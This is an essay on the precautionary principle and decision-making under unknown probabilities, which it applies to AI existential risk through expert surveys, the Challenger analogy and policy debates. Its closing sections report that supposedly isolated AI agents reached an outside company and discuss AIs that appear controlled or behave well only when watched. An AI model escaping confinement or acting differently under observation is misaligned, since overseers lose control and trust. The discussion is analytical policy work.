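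Taleb and colleagues see the opposite danger, that new measures against a threat can introduce systemic risks of their own, and they prefer to remove whatever is causing the threat. This is often wise, for instance when banks have become too dependent on each other, but an asteroid has no human cause to remove. They are harsher about the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, which they compare to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison assumes what they need to show, that the crops carry a catastrophic risk and that the poor have a safer way out.

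People who distrust climate models often oppose expensive precautions, but greater uncertainty around the same central estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose a model predicts 3 degrees of warming with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that 6 degrees would be a disaster. With a normal distribution, the chance of disaster is about 0.13 percent. Someone who trusts the model less and widens the standard deviation to 1.5 degrees should put the chance at 2.3 percent, about 17 times as high. If he also has good reason to think the model's predictions are too high, and expects 1.5 degrees of warming, the chance returns to 0.13 percent.

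### Harsanyi and the job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin when the philosopher John Rawls made it part of his theory of justice. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so under maximin he must stay, however safe the flight and however much he would love the Chicago job. By the same reasoning he could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

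Harsanyi objects that a person who uses maximin lets a possible disaster determine his behaviour, however unlikely it is. If the chance of a crash fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, his decision would stay the same. This objection is conclusive for ordinary decisions.

Rawls reserved maximin for unusual situations in which people have little idea of the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Harsanyi grants that maximin can lead to sensible choices in those situations, but only because maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

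The builder's case shows why he is largely right. Suppose the builder already has plenty of work, so that earning 1,000 more is worth only 1 to him and earning 800 more is worth 0.8, while the losses hurt as much as before. Abstaining then also maximizes his expected utility, unless the chance of failure is below about 1 in 600. Under Rawls's conditions, the two rules agree over almost the whole range of probabilities. This helps the builder even if Harsanyi is right, since he can abstain knowing only that the chance of failure is above about 1 in 600.

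People can also give the worst case extra weight without considering it alone. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. Some people dislike not knowing the probabilities, which is ambiguity aversion. Others think worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known, which is risk avoidance. A builder who knows that the chance of failure is 1 percent but gives failure a weight of 5 percent values staying exposed at 450 and the cap at 735. He buys the cap, as does the builder who thinks the chance may be anything up to 10 percent. But if a reliable study put the chance at exactly 1 percent, the ambiguity-averse builder would cancel the cap and the risk-avoidant one would keep it. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for precaution. That seems right for ruin, because knowing its probability doesn't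 make it less final.

Risk avoidance also answers Harsanyi's objection, provided that the extra weight shrinks with the probability. If the New Yorker multiplies the chance of a crash by five, he can still justify flying to Chicago.

### Catastrophes anyone can imagine

A person who looks only at how bad things could get is easy to exploit. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Nick Bostrom retold with Pascal as the victim, an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in a trillion chance that the man will keep his word, so the stranger offers more than a trillion times the value of the wallet, which makes the expected value of handing it over positive. However small a probability Pascal names, the stranger can offer a reward large enough to make up for it, and threatening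 a large enough harm would work just as well.

Someone who uses probabilities can defend himself against the stranger by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. If he thinks a promise ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be true, the stranger makes his offer worse by raising it. Someone who has given up on probabilities cannot do this. Someone who treats ruin as infinitely bad cannot either, because the stranger only has to threaten ruin, and any probability above zero is then enough to justify giving in.

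A milder case is the Loch Ness monster. Nobody has proved that it doesn't exist, so critics ask whether we should act as if it did. Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster could harm only people in or near the lake, so there is no risk of ruin. That answer works for the monster, but not for a stranger's claim that scratching one's nose could end life on Earth. To this they reply that nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. This is a good answer, but it relies on evidence that the probability is low, and their infinite harm was supposed to make such evidence irrelevant.

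It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only survivors can examine the record. Taleb has made the same complaint about financial data.

Also, an imagined catastrophe that supports a precaution can often be matched by one that counts against it. The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is that a believer may offend a jealous god other than the one he worships, or a god who dislikes people who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, a government that bans a new crop may prevent an ecological collapse, or it may cause a famine that leads to a nuclear war. If the harms are finite and the two outcomes are equally bad and equally likely, they cancel out and the government can decide on other grounds. If one is more likely, the government should guard against that one, but then it must compare their probabilities, though it need not put a number on either.

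### Harm on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. They require regulators to avoid every step that creates a risk of harm, but failing to act can also create one. If a medicines agency approves a drug, it may expose patients to an unknown side effect, and if it refuses, patients may die of the disease, so the principle seems to forbid both decisions.

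This problem doesn't show in the builder's table because abstaining costs him nothing. If he had no other work and would lose 12,000 by going out of business without the job, abstaining would have the worst outcome of all, and he would buy the cap even under maximin. People who present precaution as the safe choice usually assume, without saying so, that doing nothing has a payoff of zero whatever happens.

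Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Drawing that distinction removes many of the conflicts. If a new chemical might poison the oceans and the alternative is a somewhat smaller harvest, only the chemical risks ruin, so the principle gives a clear answer. It gives no clear answer when both options risk ruin, as in the asteroid case.

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal charge in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006), which proves that no version of the principle can meet a short list of conditions on rational choice. One of his two theorems uses a very weak version of the principle. If one action is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, we should prefer the safer one, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. Peterson combines this with the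 condition that if an action's ordinary results get worse, some reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Suppose one treatment cures 90 percent of patients and kills 2 percent, and another cures 80 percent and kills 1 percent. By the trade-off condition, there must be some reduction in deaths that exactly compensates for the lower cure rate. Say that a doctor thinks this is the one, so that the two treatments are equally good. The precautionary principle tells her to prefer the second, because it is less likely to kill. She cannot consistently regard it as both equally good and better. (Peterson's proof uses only comparisons of likelihood, along with two standard conditions on preferences.)

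Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied with three objections in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*. He argues first that Peterson assumes a full list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when there is none. His examples include the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the human disease that came from cattle with BSE. He also rejects the trade-off condition, because people who believe in precaution think that ordinary benefits cannot make up for some harms. Finally, he thinks Peterson misdescribes the principle by considering only each action's most likely fatal outcome. A regulator following that version would prefer an action with ten separate fatal outcomes, each with a 2 percent chance, to an action with a single one at 3 percent. Peterson answered, and Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown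 to Be Incoherent*.

The dispute is mainly about whether to allow trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Boyer-Kassem's refusal to allow them is hard to accept in medicine, since patients take a small risk of death under anaesthetic to have a painful knee repaired. It is more plausible when the risk is human extinction. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves further results of this kind, which illustrate how hard it is to combine the principle with any such trade-off.

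Stewart doubts that deep uncertainty can rescue the principle. He replaces Peterson's single ranking of likelihoods with a set of probabilities that may disagree, and he allows for outcomes that nobody can compare, but the contradictions remain. One of his results concerns a version of the principle in which two actions with the same chance of catastrophe must both be acceptable. If they differ only in that one is more likely to turn a profit, then by common sense only that one is acceptable, which contradicts the principle. Stewart concedes in a footnote that supporters may give up this requirement, but another of his results does not depend on it.

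Supporters could instead use ordinary benefits to decide between actions whose catastrophic risks are about equal. But they would have to say how close "about equal" is. Suppose three pesticides have catastrophic risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 percent, the riskier ones work better, and a regulator ignores differences of less than half a percentage point. He prefers the second to the first and the third to the second because they work better, but he prefers the first to the third because that difference in risk is too large to ignore. Whichever one he chooses, he thinks another is better. If he counts every difference in risk, he avoids this circle, but he must give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the risk by one part in a billion.

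### Restricting the principle

Other defenders limit when the principle applies. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adopts Rawls's three conditions for maximin and adds that the outcomes people consider must be realistic. Rawls's conditions exclude the flight to Chicago, because the traveller cares a great deal about the better job and has good statistics on plane crashes. Gardiner's added condition excludes the mugger, whose story is not realistic.

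*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices as stronger or weaker. Sailors keep a lookout, stay well clear of rocks and carry lifeboats, but they do not have to stay in port. Most of these measures resemble the builder's cap, which he could not choose under maximin as long as abstaining was free.

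In a version that Boyer-Kassem quotes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" exists by which it can lead to a catastrophe. This rule would not restrict scratching one's nose, because nobody can describe a plausible mechanism by which that would end life on Earth. Steel also applies the same test to the precaution itself, which answers Sunstein in cases where only the activity or only the precaution has such a mechanism.

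This restriction means that Steel's principle cannot help with a black swan whose mechanism nobody has yet described. The best example is the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how these chemicals could destroy ozone. The principle would have applied from then on, eleven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. It would not have applied in the preceding decades, when manufacturers were already selling the chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans.

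Maximin would not have helped either. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018) point out in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* that anyone using it must know the possible states of the world and how much he would lose in each. Their proof that unimaginable events must occur is less convincing, because it assumes that for every event that happens, a worse one happens too.

Each of these restrictions also brings back a rough probability, because calling an outcome realistic, a mechanism plausible or a risk "not negligibly unlikely" means saying that its chance is above some threshold. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds that when an estimate's margin of error includes the threshold, nobody can be confident whether the principle applies.

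The principle is still useful because it is easier to tell whether a chance is above a threshold than to estimate the chance itself. The builder needs to know only whether the chance of failure could exceed about 2 percent. But the threshold should depend on the stakes, as it did in Rudner's example of drugs and belt buckles.

A regulator must also decide what to measure against the threshold. Suppose he ignores any risk of ruin below 1 in a million, and a company divides a project with a risk of 1 in 100,000 into twenty parts with a risk of 1 in 2 million each. He would approve every part, even though he would reject the whole project. He makes the same mistake if he judges a permanent risk one year at a time, so he has to add up the risks across all parts and years before comparing the total with his threshold.

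## Should AI risk be judged by its consequences when its probability is unknown?

Some computer scientists fear that a future artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take power from people. Others think this is far-fetched. Nobody can settle the disagreement by counting past cases, because there are none. There is still an argument for taking precautions.

1. The worst outcome is irreversible, so nobody could learn from it and do better next time.
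2. Nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability.
3. Precautions would cost far less than the worst outcome.
4. So governments and companies should take precautions without waiting for a reliable estimate.

Taleb reasons in the same way about market crashes. But a precaution that takes little money or effort may still achieve nothing or do harm, so the argument must also include the premise that the precaution lowers the risk by enough to be worth taking. This premise is a claim about probability, but it can be rough if the precaution takes little money or effort.

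### The Challenger comparison

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote the paper in reply to a *Nature* editorial in which the editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already does harm. Price sees no reason to choose between the two worries. He adds that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the fears of leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, especially with the near-certainty needed to dismiss a risk this large.

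His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its January 1986 launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets, argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the investigation, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

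Those two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, but people could see that the launch should wait without knowing which was right. If a short delay is a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, it is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 1,000. Engineers who expected a catastrophe clearly thought a delay would lower it by more than that.

Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. The engineers knew which part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that worries Russell. NASA also had a committee whose job was to listen, and AI had no such institution when Price wrote. He does not discuss the difference that weakens the comparison most, which is that the engineers knew what they wanted to wait for. They wanted a warmer day, which anyone could recognize. People who ask AI developers to wait often cannot say what they should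 wait for, so the delay could be very long and a great deal could be lost because of it.

He also suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end the species. With 8 billion lives at stake, a risk of 1 in 10 million means 800 deaths on average, so by his own rule the limit is generous. Yet no developer could show from experience that its system meets even this limit, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million independent trials without a disaster.

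Taking a risk seriously may cost no more than some researchers' salaries, so the bar for doing so should be very low. But refusing to run the risk could mean halting an industry, and Price's rule alone does not show that the same bar should apply.

Price replies that the Pascal's mugging objection has little to do with AI, because the probabilities that informed people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good reply, but it depends on those probabilities. If the same people had put the risk at 1 in a trillion, Price could only have answered by doubting their expertise.

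### A duty under international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use a similar argument to claim that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence. They also argue that the right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. A state that hosts AI developers would therefore have to regulate them even though nobody has proved that their work could end human life.

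They say existing laws leave this risk out. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people, but does not directly address extinction. A California bill did address catastrophic harm from future models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

Druzin and his co-authors rest their case partly on general agreement that the risk from AI is above zero. That is too weak a starting point, since the risk from Pascal's mugger is also above zero. They would do better to argue, as Price does, that many experts put the risk from AI well above zero. However, they concede that most people who warn about it do not claim it is high. They also concede that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle.

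Even if the duty exists, it does not specify which measures a state must take. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, so a government would still have to compare what a measure costs with how much it lowers the risk. The duty would matter mainly because a government that did nothing would have to explain why.

### How far apart are the estimates?

The second premise, that nobody has a reliable estimate, is well supported. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of the answers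 ran from 0 to 70 percent.

The wording of the question and the choice of people both affect the result. The surveyors tried three wordings on randomly chosen groups and got medians of 5 or 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Those medians are fairly stable, but Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks that all such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey and that he declined after reading the questions. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to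 who chose to attend, along with changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

Well-known people disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by Roman Yampolskiy. Both are computer scientists.

People can still disagree widely about AI risk after months of discussion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", whom *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes as people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They spent months trying to persuade each other, for money. At the end, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial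 collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the worried group gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20 percent chance, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its latest panel figures, from May and June 2026. They concern a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

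Combining the 2 percent and 10 percent figures into one requires the chance of rapid progress. The institute's earlier figure of 23 percent can't be used for this, because it came from asking panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute's original wording made it look like the chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

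AI systems' answers vary much less than people's. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026, and 90 percent of them gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
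| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of people, by 2100 | 10% |
| Language models | 2026 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 10% |

The models' agreement is no reason for confidence because the models, like the 40 markets that crash together, provide little independent evidence. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks their position is probably an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train them.

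### Should a government ignore the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, agree with Price that the estimates are unreliable but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published on their website AI as Normal Technology, they look for anything that could justify a particular probability to a sceptic.

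An insurer justifies a probability with a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as the accidents of drivers in the same city. Extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have used past inventions, extinct animals and industrial accidents as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and they can use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how much dust would cause a global famine. We have no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

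That leaves judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record is not enough to make his estimates of small probabilities trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that. By a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster came out ahead, and by another method about a trillion. So someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is 1 in a million can still have an excellent record.

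They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The first scoring method also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is better off giving a higher estimate. Their suspicions are fair, but they set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because they think those who want to restrict freedom must prove their case. That rule only decides who has to argue, and a government that corrected only for errors in one direction would end up with a biased estimate of its own.

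Their political argument is stronger. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops a company from publishing its model owes that company a better reason than several forecasters' intuitions.

Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI. Both can be right, because they have different actions in mind. Price mostly wants people to take the risk seriously, which does little damage if the risk turns out to be negligible. A ban on publishing models would do a great deal of damage in that case, so its supporters should need stronger evidence. Rudner's rule gives the same result, since it requires more evidence where a mistake would be more serious, as with a toxic drug compared with a defective belt buckle.

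Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high, and noted that Narayanan and Kapoor seem oddly certain that restrictions would increase the risk. This is a good objection, and they partly answer it in their next essay.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that policies should remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Many of their proposals would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory accident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

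They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. They think nonproliferation is brittle because one flaw can affect thousands of applications if they all rely on a few companies' models, and because the defence fails once someone steals or copies a model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they add that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If secrecy gains only a few months, they would rather work on protecting hospitals and power grids and on screening orders for synthetic biology. In June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, a restriction of the kind they distrust.

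Resilience is close to Taleb's advice to change one's exposure to an event before trying to forecast it better. It suits harms from which people can recover, and forecasters agree much more about those. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Since both groups think such an event more likely than not, a government can prepare for it without a theory of superintelligence.

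Resilience is much less useful against extinction, since it requires survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some of their measures, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend these measures "cautiously" and tell governments to be ready to change course. That is reasonable if there is time to change course, but this is disputed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their view that advanced AI will spread slowly.

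### Is not knowing a reason for calm?

The economist Tyler Cowen goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In a March 2023 essay, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he recommends "radical agnosticism" about the long-term effects of AI. Nobody foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion when printing began, and he thinks nobody can foresee what AI will bring either. He treats extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also warns that people who reason at length about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a society that works.

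The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and that would not reassure anyone. If someone listed a hundred things the aliens might want, from buying uranium to spreading their religion, and gave each a 1 percent chance, the estimated danger would depend on how many harmless motives that person could invent.

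Alexander also shows that past cases do little to establish how large the risk is. A hundred or so major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but he says a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. His own estimate is 33 percent.

He is right that ignorance is no reason for calm, but he makes a similar mistake in the other direction. He says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. If so, an AI that kills everyone, one that enslaves everyone and one that leaves everyone alone would each have a 50 percent chance, and the three would add up to 150 percent. Dividing the possibilities into two therefore has the same problem he found in dividing them into a hundred.

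Alexander also leaves out the best part of Cowen's essay. Cowen imagines being asked whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that we are already leaving the ground, because the peace and slow technical change that most Americans have known are ending anyway. People therefore have to compare a risky future with AI to a risky future without it. Cowen adds that AI could help against other dangers, and that if America waits, it may face the same problem with Chinese AI.

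This is a much better argument than the one Alexander attacks, but to make it Cowen has to predict that rivals would catch up, that international agreements would fail and that the good from AI will outweigh the bad. He also believes that no one can predict even the medium-term effects of such a technology, so he should be no more confident of these predictions than of extinction.

### How much must a precaution help?

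The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a doctoral researcher in his newsletter who observes that a probability of doom matters only for particular decisions. An example shows how much difference the decision makes.

Imagine a precaution that costs 0.01 years of world output, or a little under four days' worth, and a catastrophe that would cost 100 years of it. (Both figures are invented.) If the precaution lowers the chance of the catastrophe by *d*, it saves 100*d* on average, so it is worthwhile if

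100*d* > 0.01, or *d* > 0.0001.

It has to cut the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

If the precaution also has a 10 percent chance of making people forgo benefits worth 5 years of output, its expected cost rises to 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.51 years, and it has to cut the risk by more than 0.51 percentage points to be worthwhile. That threshold is 51 times as high as before because of a side effect that probably won't happen. Supporters of precaution who count only the certain cost make the turkey's mistake of ignoring a possible large loss.

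These thresholds apply to the reduction in risk. How large the risk itself must be depends on what share of it the precaution removes.

| Share of the risk removed | Risk needed if the cost is 0.01 | Risk needed if the cost is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Half | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| A tenth | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| A hundredth | 1% | 51% |

At the lower cost, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1 percent. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12 percent and the worried experts put it at 20 percent, so both groups should support the precaution. At the higher cost, the risk has to be above 5.1 percent. The worried experts should still support the precaution, but the sceptics and the median superforecaster should not. The median AI researcher, who put the risk at 5 percent, would be almost indifferent.

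The argument from consequences justifies cheap precautions against AI risk, even for people whose probability estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, but it does not justify expensive ones.

A government that treated every AI researcher's answer as equally good would use the mean of 16.2 percent instead of the median, and would also take the expensive precaution. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that averaging guesses does not turn them into evidence. A government that agrees with them cannot use the mean to justify the precaution, but it cannot reject the precaution by calculation either, because it has no lower number to use instead.

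In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. They can expect AI to turn out well and still want a precaution that sacrifices little, like someone who is 99 percent sure that a plant is safe but leaves it alone.

It is often harder to judge what share of the risk a precaution removes than to judge the risk itself. A new inspection office may catch a dangerous system, or it may create paperwork without reducing the risk. The cost may also recur. A precaution that costs 0.01 years of output every year from 2027 to 2100 costs 0.74 years of output in total. If the catastrophe is valued at 100 years of output, the precaution has to cut the risk over that period by more than 0.74 percentage points. Someone who cares about distant generations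 could value the catastrophe at 10,000 years of output instead, which divides every threshold by 100. But the benefits forgone might last as long, and then their value would have to rise too.

### The harm from waiting

Medicine is the clearest example of a benefit that people could lose by pausing AI. Suppose AI would produce treatments that save 500,000 lives a year, and a one-year pause delays them all by a year. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the pause saves more lives than the delay loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. If the treatments would instead save 5 million lives a year and the pause delays them by ten years, 50 million lives are lost, and the pause has to cut the risk by more than 1 in 160. A modest belief in the danger is enough to support the first pause, but supporting the second requires good grounds for thinking that the decade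 would make AI much safer.

People who died because a pause delayed a treatment would also be easier to identify than people the pause saved. Voters might then turn against a pause that was right, as they did against Taleb's hypothetical legislator who required locked cockpit doors.

When one company pauses, rivals who carry on can reduce or reverse the benefit. Suppose five companies each add 1 percentage point to the risk. If one stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls by a full point, enough to justify even the expensive precaution. If its customers move to a less careful rival, whose contribution rises from 1 point to 1.8, the risk falls by only 0.2 points, which justifies only the cheap one. If the rival's contribution rises to 2.2, the pause increases the risk by 0.2 points. Narayanan and Kapoor say more generally in their 2025 essay that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain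 in direction as well as in size.

The claim that consequences are easier to know than probabilities has a serious problem. We know roughly how bad extinction would be, but we know far less about what a law or a pause would do, which is the consequence a government has to judge.

The presence of rivals is a stronger argument against one company pausing alone than against all of them pausing together. An agreement to pause would remove all 5 points if all five companies kept to it. Cowen thinks such agreements can't be reached, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could enforce one, because the knowledge of how to build these systems is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling.

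The 2026 panel's forecasts give little support to Cowen's hope that AI will protect us from other dangers. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI, which leaves about 5 percent for everything else. If AI progresses slowly, the median risk from AI is 2 percent, and the typical expert attributes about 30 percent of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of a little under 7 percent, which again leaves about 5 percent for other causes. Subtracting medians is crude, but the results don't suggest that the experts expect rapid progress to make other catastrophes much rarer.

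### Can anyone cap the exposure?

An investor can limit his losses from an AI company by selling his shares, but he has no similar way to limit what he would lose if humanity went extinct. The companies' owners can lose no more money than they invested, and other people bear the rest of the damage. This puts them in the position of the insurance seller who keeps his bonus after the crash. They have some reason to be careful, because an extinction would kill them too. But if an accident killed a million strangers, the owners would still lose only their investment.

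So any cap has to limit what the AI can do. A company can keep a system off the internet, restrict who uses it or release it in stages. The AI Act requires certain systems to have a safe way to shut them down, although Druzin and colleagues doubt how well this would work.

Such a cap, whether it is the seller's insurance policy or a barrier around an AI, can fail if the assumptions behind it are wrong. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had reached an outside company in July. This is only weak evidence about extinction, since a system can escape from a badly built enclosure without being able to threaten humanity. But it is a strong reason not to assume that the possible loss is limited just because a system is called isolated.

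Releasing AI in stages works well for errors that show up early. If a system gives dangerous medical advice to 200 patients, its developer can correct it before it reaches 200 million. Staged release works badly for a system that behaves well only while its developers are watching. The possible causes of disaster that Kauk listed for the language models included AIs appearing to be under control when they are not. For such a system, 1,000 days without incident in a laboratory are weak evidence of safety, just as 1,000 breakfasts were for the turkey.

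OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would require developers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Without this requirement, a regulator who wants to stop a release has to show that the system is dangerous. The proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as Price's rule suggests it should when an error could be catastrophic.

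No developer could prove that the risk of extinction is below 1 in 10 million. But a developer could make narrower claims that other people can test, such as that the system lacks the skills to attack a power grid or cannot leave the computers it runs on. Skilled attackers could test the second claim severely, in Mayo's sense, by trying to help the system escape before anyone relies on its confinement. The regulator would still have to decide how much testing is enough.

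Narayanan and Kapoor might object that such a rule can become a licence that only the largest companies can afford. The calculation should include that cost. A safety case that takes a month and covers only the few most capable systems is probably close to the cheap precaution. If every university laboratory had to complete one before publishing its work, the rule would be closer to the expensive precaution, and its supporters would need a much better estimate of the risk than anyone has produced.
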